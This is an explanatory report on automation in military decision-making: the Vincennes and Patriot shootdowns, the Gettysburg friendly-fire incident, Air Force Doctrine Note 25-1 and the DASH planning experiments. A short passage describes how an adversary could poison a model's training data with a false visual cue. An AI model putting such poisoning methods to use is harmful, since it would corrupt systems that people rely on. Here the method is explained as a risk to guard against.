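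If software acts unless a person ashore vetoes it, a lost link also leaves it with no human on the loop, even though nobody has changed its settings. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to break off or ask for instructions outside its limits, but that rule does not cover a planning program that sends drones or moves fuel. Designers have to decide in advance what such a program does when no answer can reach it. Letting a drone finish its search is probably fine, but any decision that could start a fight should pass to the destroyer's captain, who can still see the freighter even if the ship has lost contact with the fleet.

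## Automated air defense: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Navies automated ship defenses decades before the current wave of AI because a missile may leave a crew only seconds to react. Directive 3000.09 now exempts these defenses from senior review. If a warship's radar antenna stands 15 meters above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 3 meters, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 23 kilometers away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound then reaches the ship in about 80 seconds, and one flying at 700 meters per second takes 33. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, identify it, choose a weapon and fire early enough to hit it at a safe distance.

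Air defense also suits simple software better than land war does, because radar measures an aircraft's position and speed directly, and aircraft in flight cannot hide under trees as ground vehicles can. Programmers could therefore write fixed rules, such as classifying a fast object as a missile if it heads straight for the radar and sends no friendly code. The systems involved in shooting down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly jets in 2003 followed rules of this kind and did not learn from data.

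### Orders written in advance

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to the ship's computers and weapons. It can track more than 100 targets, and the Navy designed it to cover every step "from detection to kill", according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The captain sets much of its behavior beforehand through doctrine statements, which are computer rules that each pair a condition with a response, rather than doctrine in the usual sense.

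A hypothetical doctrine statement might cover any object within 15 nautical miles that flies below 100 meters, moves faster than 500 knots, heads for the ship and sends no friendly code. The system might respond by sounding an alarm, assigning a missile and waiting, or firing. The captain could switch the statement on in a dangerous strait and off near a busy airport. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes the general function in ship combat systems, in which people enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The actual settings are secret, and the public version of the Vincennes investigation leaves the passage on them blank.

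The specification also distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of matching weapons to threats. Broadly, an operator makes the match in manual mode, while in semiautomatic mode the computer prepares it for a person to approve. In automatic mode the computer makes the match, and if the captain has also authorized automatic firing, the weapon engages unless somebody stops it. One ship can use several settings at once. On the day Vincennes shot down the airliner, its working close-in gun was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, while its long-range missiles needed an operator to press a button and the captain to turn a key.

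A captain who activates an automatic rule exercises command by deciding what to do about a whole class of objects before any of them appears. Command by negation deals with one action at a time. Authorizing fire in advance can be the more careful method, because the captain can think through the rule and test it without time pressure. But the captain has to foresee which harmless aircraft might also fit the rule's description.

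### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On July 3, 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. The table is based on the reconstruction in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Times are in Iranian local time, and distances are in nautical miles.

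| Time | What Aegis recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new aircraft 47 miles away, sending code 6760, of a type civilian aircraft use | An operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | Climbing through 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | About 4,000 feet, 40 miles away | The ship sent its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet, still sending 6760 | The supervisor reported a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and another operator labeled the aircraft "F-14" |
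| 10:21 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | The ship announced that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned |
| 10:22 | Passing 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain held fire, though some operators thought the aircraft was descending |
| 10:23 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet | An operator reported falling altitude, and the captain decided to fire |
| 10:24 | 13,500 feet at impact, 8 miles away | The captain had turned the key, launching two missiles |

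All 290 people on board died. The airliner had climbed steadily from takeoff, inside its assigned airway.

Capt. Will Rogers III made the decision to fire. Rear Adm. Anthony Less, the regional task force commander, had agreed to it from another ship and told Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. But Less had no usable live data link and could not check the identification, so his agreement added no evidence that it was correct.

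The F-14 code came from a separate device that queried aircraft in a chosen area. That area did not follow the airliner automatically, and the supervisor left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never recorded a military code from the airliner, but the "F-14" label appeared on a large shared screen.

An officer on Vincennes stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged this by raising a hand. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, a sailor judged that the aircraft was an airliner, and the ship's captain decided it was no threat. Another sailor recalled helping to tell the frigate's tactical officer that it was an airliner, but the officer didn't remember hearing this.

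### Right data, poor displays

The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. They wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of information. Rogers instead relied on an air-defense adviser, who relied on an increasingly agitated operator's reports that the aircraft was descending. The adviser's console showed the correct altitude, but the adviser later testified to having "reacted to people" instead of data.

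Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently. As with the two reports on the truck, the four crew members' agreement could have been no stronger evidence than one person's belief.

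It is also unclear how much the false report of a descent mattered. Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unlikely to have decided the matter for Rogers, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield, did not answer warnings and could have attacked from its real altitude. If Crowe was right, a better display alone might not have saved the airliner. Gen. George Crist of Central Command thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Both officers approved of Rogers's decision given the information available.

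*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts more blame on the design. The large screens could not show altitude, and operators had to compare numbers taken at different times to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. In the 1970s, an engineer at RCA, the contractor, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing. An operator under stress could also have read out the shrinking distance as altitude.

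Navy captain Kristen Dotterway later reconstructed the incident and found another possible cause. Vincennes first labeled the airliner 4474, but the system switched it to 4131, the number Sides was using, and gave 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have heard about an aircraft that was descending. The 1988 investigators had ruled out one kind of track mix-up on the data link, but their timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the supposed F-14's speed as 445 knots, close to that aircraft's speed and well above the airliner's, which was about 380. This supports Dotterway's account but does not prove it.

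The data were largely right, but people misread them, and the design made this mistake easy. The first public account repeated the errors. Crowe initially said that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the code reader follow the selected aircraft. They also wanted crews to train with dense civilian traffic, for instance with some target drones flown like airliners. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The rules of engagement stayed the same, but the investigators proposed radio warnings that would quote an aircraft's code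 and position, because the old warnings had not made clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

### Patriot shoots down a Tornado

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic logic to Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles. Shooting at almost anything that looked like a missile made sense during a nuclear attack at the edge of space, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

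Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes that had to coincide:

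- Programmers had based the classification rules on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the rules were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land.
- The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder mode.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and a poor view of the surrounding airspace.

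The Patriot crew obeyed the rules of engagement. Their training taught them to fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This precaution failed about ten days later.

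Patriot radars operating close together had interfered with each other and produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

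A person had therefore given the order that led to the launch but had not decided to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same 30 days. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The panel found that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It also criticized the transponders, which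 had performed poorly in earlier exercises, and the weak links between air defense systems.

### Opposite mistakes

The Aegis data were correct in 1988, and the crew would probably have done better to rely on them more. In 2003, Patriot misidentified the jets, and its crews should have relied on it less. A general instruction to trust the computer would have helped the airliner but not the jets, and an instruction to trust people might have done the reverse.

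In both cases, people had little chance to check the conclusion they were given. On Vincennes, it was a label a colleague had entered on a shared screen. Patriot's computers displayed their conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, and an icon for an incoming missile does not show how loosely the target fits the definition of one. An independent source of evidence would have been more useful in either case than another approval. That source could have been the frigate's assessment for Vincennes and a working link to the wider air picture for the Patriot battery.

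The Army had less excuse for missing the problem. It admitted in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' awareness of other aircraft, as Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper that a member of the Army's investigating team later said had predicted what happened.

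After the second shooting, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defense. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile may arrive before a distant headquarters can respond, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

The Army later added oversight to engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The Defense Science Board had called for software and displays that gave operators more control. In Britain, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after takeoff. But Hawley found in 2017 that Patriot training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not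 follow the script. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

### USS Gettysburg and the systems today

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that both systems can still select and engage targets under defined conditions. That ability remains valuable against a large salvo, which could overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot.

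Friendly fire incidents have continued. On December 22, 2024, in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting and narrowly missed another. The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The airmen survived without major injuries.

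In this case, the system failed to show that the aircraft was friendly, as with the Tornado, and people treated an uncertain contact as a definite threat, as on Vincennes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment that led to the error. The U.S. Navy also blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. The Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

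None of these explanations depends on machine learning, which would make some errors harder to trace. The British board could identify the rule that the Tornado matched and recommend a narrower one. A classifier trained on thousands of radar tracks might mistake fewer jets for missiles, but it would have no single rule to correct. Engineers would have to retrain it and then test whether the new version had started to mistake other friendly aircraft for threats.

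## The US Air Force's doctrine note on AI

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) bases how freely a machine may act on the consequences of its mistakes. Software that sometimes misfiles a repair request could work with little supervision, but software that might mistake a friendly jet for a missile, as Patriot's did in 2003, would need more. The Air Force plans most of a theater's flying in one headquarters, so a single tool there can affect hundreds of flights a day.

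### One commander for a theater's aircraft

In wartime, one air component commander directs air operations across a theater, such as the Middle East. This officer leads the Air Force units there and usually directs aircraft that the other services make available. The commander works through an air operations center, which has divisions for strategy, combat plans, combat operations, intelligence and air mobility (transport and refueling), according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025).

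This arrangement suits air power because aircraft are scarce and can cross a theater in hours. If three Army corps each controlled ten fighters and the enemy attacked only one corps, that corps would have ten aircraft while the other twenty were held back in case the other corps were attacked. A single commander could send all thirty. Aircraft from different bases also share tankers and airspace, so someone has to settle competing claims. The LeMay Center's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), a set of official summaries from the Air Force's doctrine writers, concludes that air power must be "centrally controlled by an Airman".

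The center's main product is the air tasking order, a daily document that tells units which missions to fly and when. The U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle* divides the work into six stages. For a campaign to cut off supplies to an enemy port, they would run roughly as follows:

1. The commander sets the objective and the priorities.
2. Analysts identify the bridges and depots on which the supplies depend.
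3. Planners choose weapons for these targets and allocate aircraft.
4. The staff writes the order, including tankers and timings, and sends it to the units.
5. Units plan the details and fly the missions, while the center changes the order as events require.
6. Analysts assess whether fewer supplies are reaching the port.

The stages overlap and repeat. On a three-day schedule, a center typically carries out one order while it prepares the next two. Centers used a 72-hour schedule in the 1991 Gulf War, and Maj. Gen. Thomas Deale, then director of operations at Air Combat Command, later called that method "archaic", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defense Daily's *AFRL Seeks Significant Reduction in Air Tasking Order Planning Time* reports that the Air Force's research laboratory has asked companies how AI and interactive gaming could shorten the planning.

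### Delegation in doctrine and in practice

For more than 45 years, the Air Force summed up its approach as "centralized control, decentralized execution", meaning that the center decided what to attack and crews decided how to carry out the mission. In 2021 the service changed the formula to centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution. Coleman's *Distributed Control* (2023) calls the change quiet but radical, while Mulgund's *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* describes it as an evolution of the older idea.

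The new middle term means the air commander can give a subordinate commander authority to plan and run a whole operation. Decentralized execution delegates less. The leader of a large strike may adapt the mission in flight but does not choose the campaign's targets.

The command publication's example of distributed control comes from the Gulf War. A composite wing with its own fighters, tankers and reconnaissance aircraft received three broad tasks in northern Iraq, including keeping the Iraqi air force from using its northern bases. The wing wrote its own tasking order and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. The air commander's headquarters kept authority over the wing's plans and occasionally assigned it a mission directly.

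A force that can work this way is harder to paralyze, because some wings can keep planning even if an enemy destroys the main center or jams its links. But the same publication acknowledges that centralized control through the main center is still preferred, and that lower headquarters lack the staff and equipment to run the process themselves. For now, Mulgund's "evolution" describes the practice better than Coleman's "radical". The 2023 doctrine on mission command conceded that recent decades had "typified centralization at all levels", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Decentralize and Conquer*. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) finds that the principle of distributing decisions is still not fully put into practice.

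AI could either centralize planning or help distribute it. Software that builds a tasking order faster makes the main center more capable and gives it less reason to delegate. The same software on a laptop at a remote base could let a dozen planners do work that now needs a much larger staff.

### Authoritative, "but not directive"

The Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1 on April 8, 2025. The note is authoritative and informational "but not directive", and as with other doctrine, an airman may depart from it. The Smart Book says the note covers the "what" and the "why" of adopting AI without giving orders on the "how". The LeMay Center's announcement, *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, calls it a "doctrinal bridge" between current policy and emerging operational needs.

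Readers can easily mistake the note for binding policy. Publicity for a training video at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi described it as the department's "official policy", according to DVIDS's *Dragon CLAWS Series Premieres Video on Official AI Models*. A unit that makes the same mistake might think it has met a binding standard when it has only followed advice.

The note's central idea is human-machine teaming, in which AI strengthens what people can do and people supply judgment. Airmen, the service's word for all its members, decide whether a tool suits the job and how far to rely on it. This is sensible for a service whose jobs range from repairing engines to planning air strikes. It is also demanding for individual airmen, who may know their own work well but know little about the software.

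The note includes definitions of a human in, on and out of the loop but does not endorse them. This is reasonable because the labels don't describe how carefully a person checks the AI's output. But without the labels or a substitute, two bases could supervise the same tool quite differently and both comply with the note.

### How much autonomy a task allows

The note ties the machine's autonomy to the consequences of error rather than to fixed categories. It allows more autonomy where an occasional error is tolerable and calls for closer human control where an error would be serious.

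Suppose a program sorts 1,000 repair requests a day and sends 2 percent of them to the wrong workshop. If each of those 20 mistakes wastes ten minutes of a mechanic's time, the mechanics lose 200 minutes a day. Having a person check every request for one minute would take 1,000 minutes, so letting the program work alone saves time. If a program with the same error rate approved 50 attacks a day, about one of them would be wrong, which no commander could accept.

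The calculation assumes that mistakes are spread out. If a software update misroutes every request for one type of aircraft, the 20 mistakes may all fall on the same squadron and ground it. An average error rate would not show this risk, so whoever grants the autonomy also needs to know how the tool fails.

Who judges an error tolerable also matters. A planning team saves hours by letting software arrange refueling, but the pilots run short of fuel if the software gets it wrong, so the team might accept a risk that the pilots would refuse.

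### Complicated and complex problems

The note also distinguishes complicated problems, which suit AI, from complex ones, which do not. A complicated problem has many parts, but they behave fairly predictably, so planners can calculate a good answer and check it. Scheduling 300 flights around a limited number of tankers is one example. In a complex problem, the parts react to one another and to whatever the planner does, so an answer that worked before may not work again.

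Nuclear deterrence is the note's example of complexity. A country deters an attack by convincing an opponent that the consequences would be unbearable, so deterrence depends on what each government believes about the other. Software can estimate how many missiles would survive a first strike, but it has far less evidence for predicting whether a rival leader will see a bomber alert as a warning or as preparation for an attack. There has never been a war in which two nuclear-armed powers used nuclear weapons against each other, so a model has no records of one to learn from.

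Air Force and Space Force officials nevertheless want AI in the systems around that decision. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that they see uses for it in processing intelligence, speeding up decisions and delivering orders, but insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible as long as the supporting work is limited to complicated questions. An AI summary that describes the bomber alert as "aggressive" exceeds that limit, because the word already implies a judgment on the complex question.

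Most command problems have both complicated and complex parts. In the tasking cycle, allocating aircraft and writing the order are largely complicated, while choosing the objective and judging its effect on the enemy are largely complex. The distinction is therefore more useful for dividing up a job than for deciding whether to use AI for it at all.

### Escalation, poisoned data and lost skill

The note warns that AI could speed up escalation. If two countries each use software that recommends responses to the other's aircraft, one side's software might detect extra patrols and recommend moving fighters forward. The other side's software might then detect the fighters and recommend activating missile radars. Each recommendation may be reasonable by itself, but the exchange could take only minutes, leaving no time for a phone call between governments. An officer who approves every step still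 contributes to the escalation if nobody is watching the whole sequence.

An enemy could also poison the data used to train a model, which is harder to notice. It might park its launchers under a particular kind of netting for a year, knowing that satellites are photographing them. A model trained on those pictures may learn to recognize the netting instead of the launchers. When war comes, the enemy moves the netting from the launchers to empty trucks. The model would score well on every test that used the old pictures, so accuracy in peacetime offers little protection.

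The third warning is that people who take over when a machine fails usually do so in the hardest conditions, after months in which the software did the routine work that would have kept them in practice. Hawley criticized Patriot training for a similar weakness. The Air Force's command publication recommends that airmen train in human-machine teams to develop suitable levels of trust and skepticism. That training helps them judge the machine's advice, but they also need practice with the machine switched off.

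### Checking a refueling planner

The note's appendix is meant to help airmen assess whether and how to apply AI tools in their own work. In a hypothetical example of such an assessment, an air operations center is considering a program that matches tankers with fighters for 90 refuelings a day. The staff take six hours to do this by hand, and the program takes two minutes. The center tests the program on 50 past days, or 4,500 refuelings, and finds 45 mistakes. Forty would waste fuel or time, and five would leave fighters without enough fuel to get home.

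The table puts the note's main concerns to this tool as questions.

| Question | Answer | What the center does |
|---|---|---|
| Is the problem complicated or complex? | Fuel use and timing are complicated, but enemy attacks on tankers make the choice of flying areas complex | Officers choose the areas, and the program schedules within them |
| Are the data suitable? | All 50 days come from exercises in which no tanker was lost | Repeats the trial with tankers removed at random |
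| Which errors are tolerable? | Wasted time is, but stranded fighters are not | Lets the program shift timings by up to ten minutes and has a planner approve larger changes |
| Could an enemy corrupt the inputs? | Fuel and weather reports arrive over a shared network | Compares a sample with reports from crews |
| Can people take over? | They can now, but perhaps not after a year with the program | Has staff plan one day a month by hand |
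| Who is responsible? | Nobody yet | Names an officer to set the limits and review failures |

The program is 99 percent accurate, but five dangerous mistakes in 50 days is still one every ten days. Even a ten-minute delay could strand a fighter that is already low on fuel, so the answer to the third question is too generous.

The center can fix this without a better AI model by using an ordinary program to calculate how much fuel each fighter will have left and reject any schedule that takes a fighter below a safe reserve. That check makes it much more reasonable to let the AI adjust timings. The sliding rule works better if it considers how easily someone can catch an error as well as how much harm it would do. A wrong fuel figure is easy to catch with arithmetic, but a wrong guess about an enemy's intentions may not show up until it is too late.

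### Whether people still command

The sliding rule only partly supports the principle that AI informs and people command. People keep close control of serious decisions, but the machine may make minor ones alone, as when the refueling program moves a tanker by eight minutes.

A commander arguably exercises authority by setting the limit, as an Aegis captain does by activating a rule in advance, provided the commander did set the limit and can change it. But the note leaves room for someone much more junior to grant the autonomy, and because it is non-directive, it cannot require that person to report it. The air commander might not know which parts of the tasking order a machine had adjusted.

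Minor decisions can also combine into a major one. Dozens of small timing changes may leave no tanker free at noon, when the commander wants to send a second wave of aircraft. The commander still has full authority, but the software's changes have removed that option. The limits should therefore cover the combined effect of a tool's changes, such as the number of tankers left in reserve, as well as the size of each change.

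The Air Force's command publication, which appeared three months before the note, is firmer. It says AI may aid all forms of military decision-making but calls on commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", "especially" over the use of force. Directive 3000.09 applies that phrase to weapons, and the publication extends it to other decisions, including plans. "Appropriate" is as vague here as in the directive, and the sliding rule is one way to make it more definite. Together, the two texts let a machine make small decisions but give a commander grounds to ask who allowed it to.

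### What has changed since April 2025

The note's warnings have held up better than its description of what AI does. According to the Smart Book, human-machine teaming combines human intuition with AI's speed at processing data, and the AI serves as a "tireless digital wingman". That division of labor was already too simple in 2025 and is now out of date. General-purpose models write plans, compare alternatives and carry out long tasks as agents, which is work the note's description would assign to human intuition. The Air Force's own DASH experiments have since tested machines against people at planning.

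The advice to keep AI to complicated problems is also outdated as a description of what AI can do, since a current model can produce a well-argued analysis of a deterrence crisis. The advice holds up better as a caution about evidence. People may be unable to tell whether the analysis is right, because even a more capable model has no nuclear wars to learn from and nobody can safely test its advice.

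The Smart Book's definition of AI is flawed in a different way because it describes AI as enabling "complex, rules-based autonomy". That phrase fits the Patriot missile system of 2003 better than a model that has learned from data.

The Air Force does not appear to have replaced the note. The Smart Book of April 20, 2026 lists it as current. The LeMay Center's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) records six revised publications, all released on May 1, and lists other revisions as next or in progress. None of these is a new AI note. The Air Force is instead adding AI to doctrine on other subjects, including the revised publication on countering weapons of mass destruction.

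The larger change came in a strategy for the Air Force and the Space Force, which the Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared for release on April 17. It calls for an "AI-first force". The strategy keeps human-machine teaming and plans training for people who manage AI agents, but it describes threats as "too fast, too numerous, and too complex for human operators to manage alone". It thus treats complexity as a reason to use more AI, whereas the doctrine note had treated it as a reason to limit AI's role.

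The strategy also shifts the department's AI board from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal". Testers are to produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist". The strategy partly continues the sliding rule, since it calls for the rigor of testing to match the risk of the mission. A short set of questions like those for the refueling planner would fit that approach, since a staff could answer most of them in a day or two.

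The conflict over incentives is harder to resolve. The strategy makes "mission owners", the officials who bring AI into each area of work, responsible above all for delivering capability "at speed". Under the doctrine note, people in such positions can also decide which errors are tolerable. An official whose main duty is speed has a reason to tolerate errors that the pilots who depend on the tool would not. The department has promised a separate implementation plan with rules on who decides what. That plan could remove much of the conflict by giving those pilots a say in which errors are tolerable.

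## The Air Force's DASH experiments: planning by people and by machines

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments that compared people with software at parts of battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight. The experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), each lasted two weeks and took place in Las Vegas. The service's Doctrine Note 25-1 leaves judgment to people, but DASH gave software some of the work that normally requires judgment. In the third sprint, the best program produced valid plans about twice as often as people.

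### Thirteen decisions

The experiments grew out of the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), the Air Force's plan for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. ABMS is an architecture, not a single product, and it now feeds into the DAF Battle Network. DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* reports that officials worried companies were building early tools on flawed or outdated ideas of how battle management works. Such tools could have led commanders to make bad decisions faster.

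Col. Jonathan Zall and his colleagues responded with the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which breaks command and control into decisions and lists the information each one needs. A programmer can then see what goes into a decision and what should come out. In *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, Brown explains that Zall wanted to identify which tasks suit machines and which need a person, and mentions a September 2024 forerunner of DASH.

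The model dates from 2022 and has 52 decisions, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* reports. Thirteen belong to battle management, including parsing orders and improving situational understanding. The 2025 sprints tested three of the 13, and the output of each feeds into the next:

- *Perceive actionable entity*: work out what the force could do about something it has found, and which of those actions are possible, permissible and desirable.
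- *Match effectors*: rank the weapons or other means of carrying out the action.
- *Generate battle courses of action*: add the supporting forces, routes and timing.

For the truck on the coast road, the first decision might produce three possible actions: strike it, keep watching it or send a patrol. The second might assign an aircraft to the strike and a drone to the watching. The third would give the aircraft a tanker, a route and a time. The official definition of the first decision covers rescue and resupply as well as targeting, so the patrol belongs on the list. DefenseScoop describes the same decision more narrowly, as whether an object should become a target, and a programmer working from that description could easily leave the patrol out again.

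### How a sprint works

| | Date | Decision tested | Software teams | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | Four companies, one military | US and Canadian |
| DASH 2 | July 2025 | Match effectors | Six companies, one military | US |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | Six companies, one military | US, Canadian and British |

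At the start of a sprint, air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons during a fight, work through a simulated battle without AI. The software teams watch them, ask questions and start writing code. The teams test it in 45-minute simulations, often with a battle manager sitting next to them. At the end, the battle managers work through similar but not identical problems with the software's help, and assessors compare the speed, number and quality of the answers.

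In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, then commander of the squadron that hosts the sprints, says the aim is to find out whether the process improves, not which company is best. The Air Force uses the results to write requirements for software it might buy later.

In DASH 1, battle managers' average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been when they used the software, Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The programs responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. The battle managers did the unaided run first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to explain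 a sevenfold increase in speed, but the Air Force could measure its effect by having half the crews start with the software.

### DASH 2: eight seconds against sixteen minutes

In the second sprint, aircraft had to enter enemy territory, attack and get out, and the software ranked ways to destroy each target. A participating captain said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a single option can require weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. The choices also included Army missile defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools.

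The best-known figures come from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the ABMS team. Software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three, so the software delivered its list 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software was 400 times faster, based on the time per option, which was 0.8 seconds for the software and 5.3 minutes for people.

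Col. John Ohlund, who directs the ABMS team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, a much lower figure. If people took 16 minutes, the software would have taken one minute. Ohlund may have averaged in slower programs or included the time an operator needed to use the list. The human baseline also varied, since one airman said the unaided process took about ten minutes.

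The counts of options are just as hard to reconcile. Ten options are about three times as many as three, but the official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports 30 times as many. Gen. Claude seems to have been describing a single list, while the release covers a longer run in which two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Each company therefore produced about one solution every 0.6 seconds, close to the general's figure. But at three options every 16 minutes, people would produce about 11 in an hour, less than one five-hundredth of each company's total. The 30-fold figure is therefore probably an average across all the programs or was counted differently.

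The two accounts also describe the quality of the software's options differently. According to the release, the software's accuracy was on par with human performance, whereas Gen. Claude cautioned that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable." Both can be true if people also made many mistakes. But at the same error rate, a longer list contains more errors. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, so a list of three would have about one bad option, and 6,000 solutions would have about 1,800. According to the release, a single change to that company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations to more than 90 percent.

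The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that Gen. Claude's example of a bad option was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day. Such a weapon homes in on heat, which thick cloud can hide. Finney told DefenseScoop that some answers were wrong because the Air Force had not given the programs any weather data. A battle manager would consider the weather without a reminder. Adding weather data to the software is straightforward, but someone has to notice that it is missing, and other missing factors may be less obvious.

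Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command and control programs, wants to start with narrow uses of AI, where people still have a good sense of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The mix of weapons in DASH 2 made that kind of judgment harder, since an airman who has never worked with a destroyer has little sense of what it can do. But the wide choice was also one of the software's main benefits. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that his first thought for investigating a contact would be an RC-135 reconnaissance plane, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

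### DASH 3: 97 percent against 48

The third sprint required complete courses of action. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged. Others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift.

People typically took around 19 minutes to generate plans, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best program reached 97 percent and that the AI systems could generate plans in under a minute. The organizers observed no hallucinations (output that an AI has made up).

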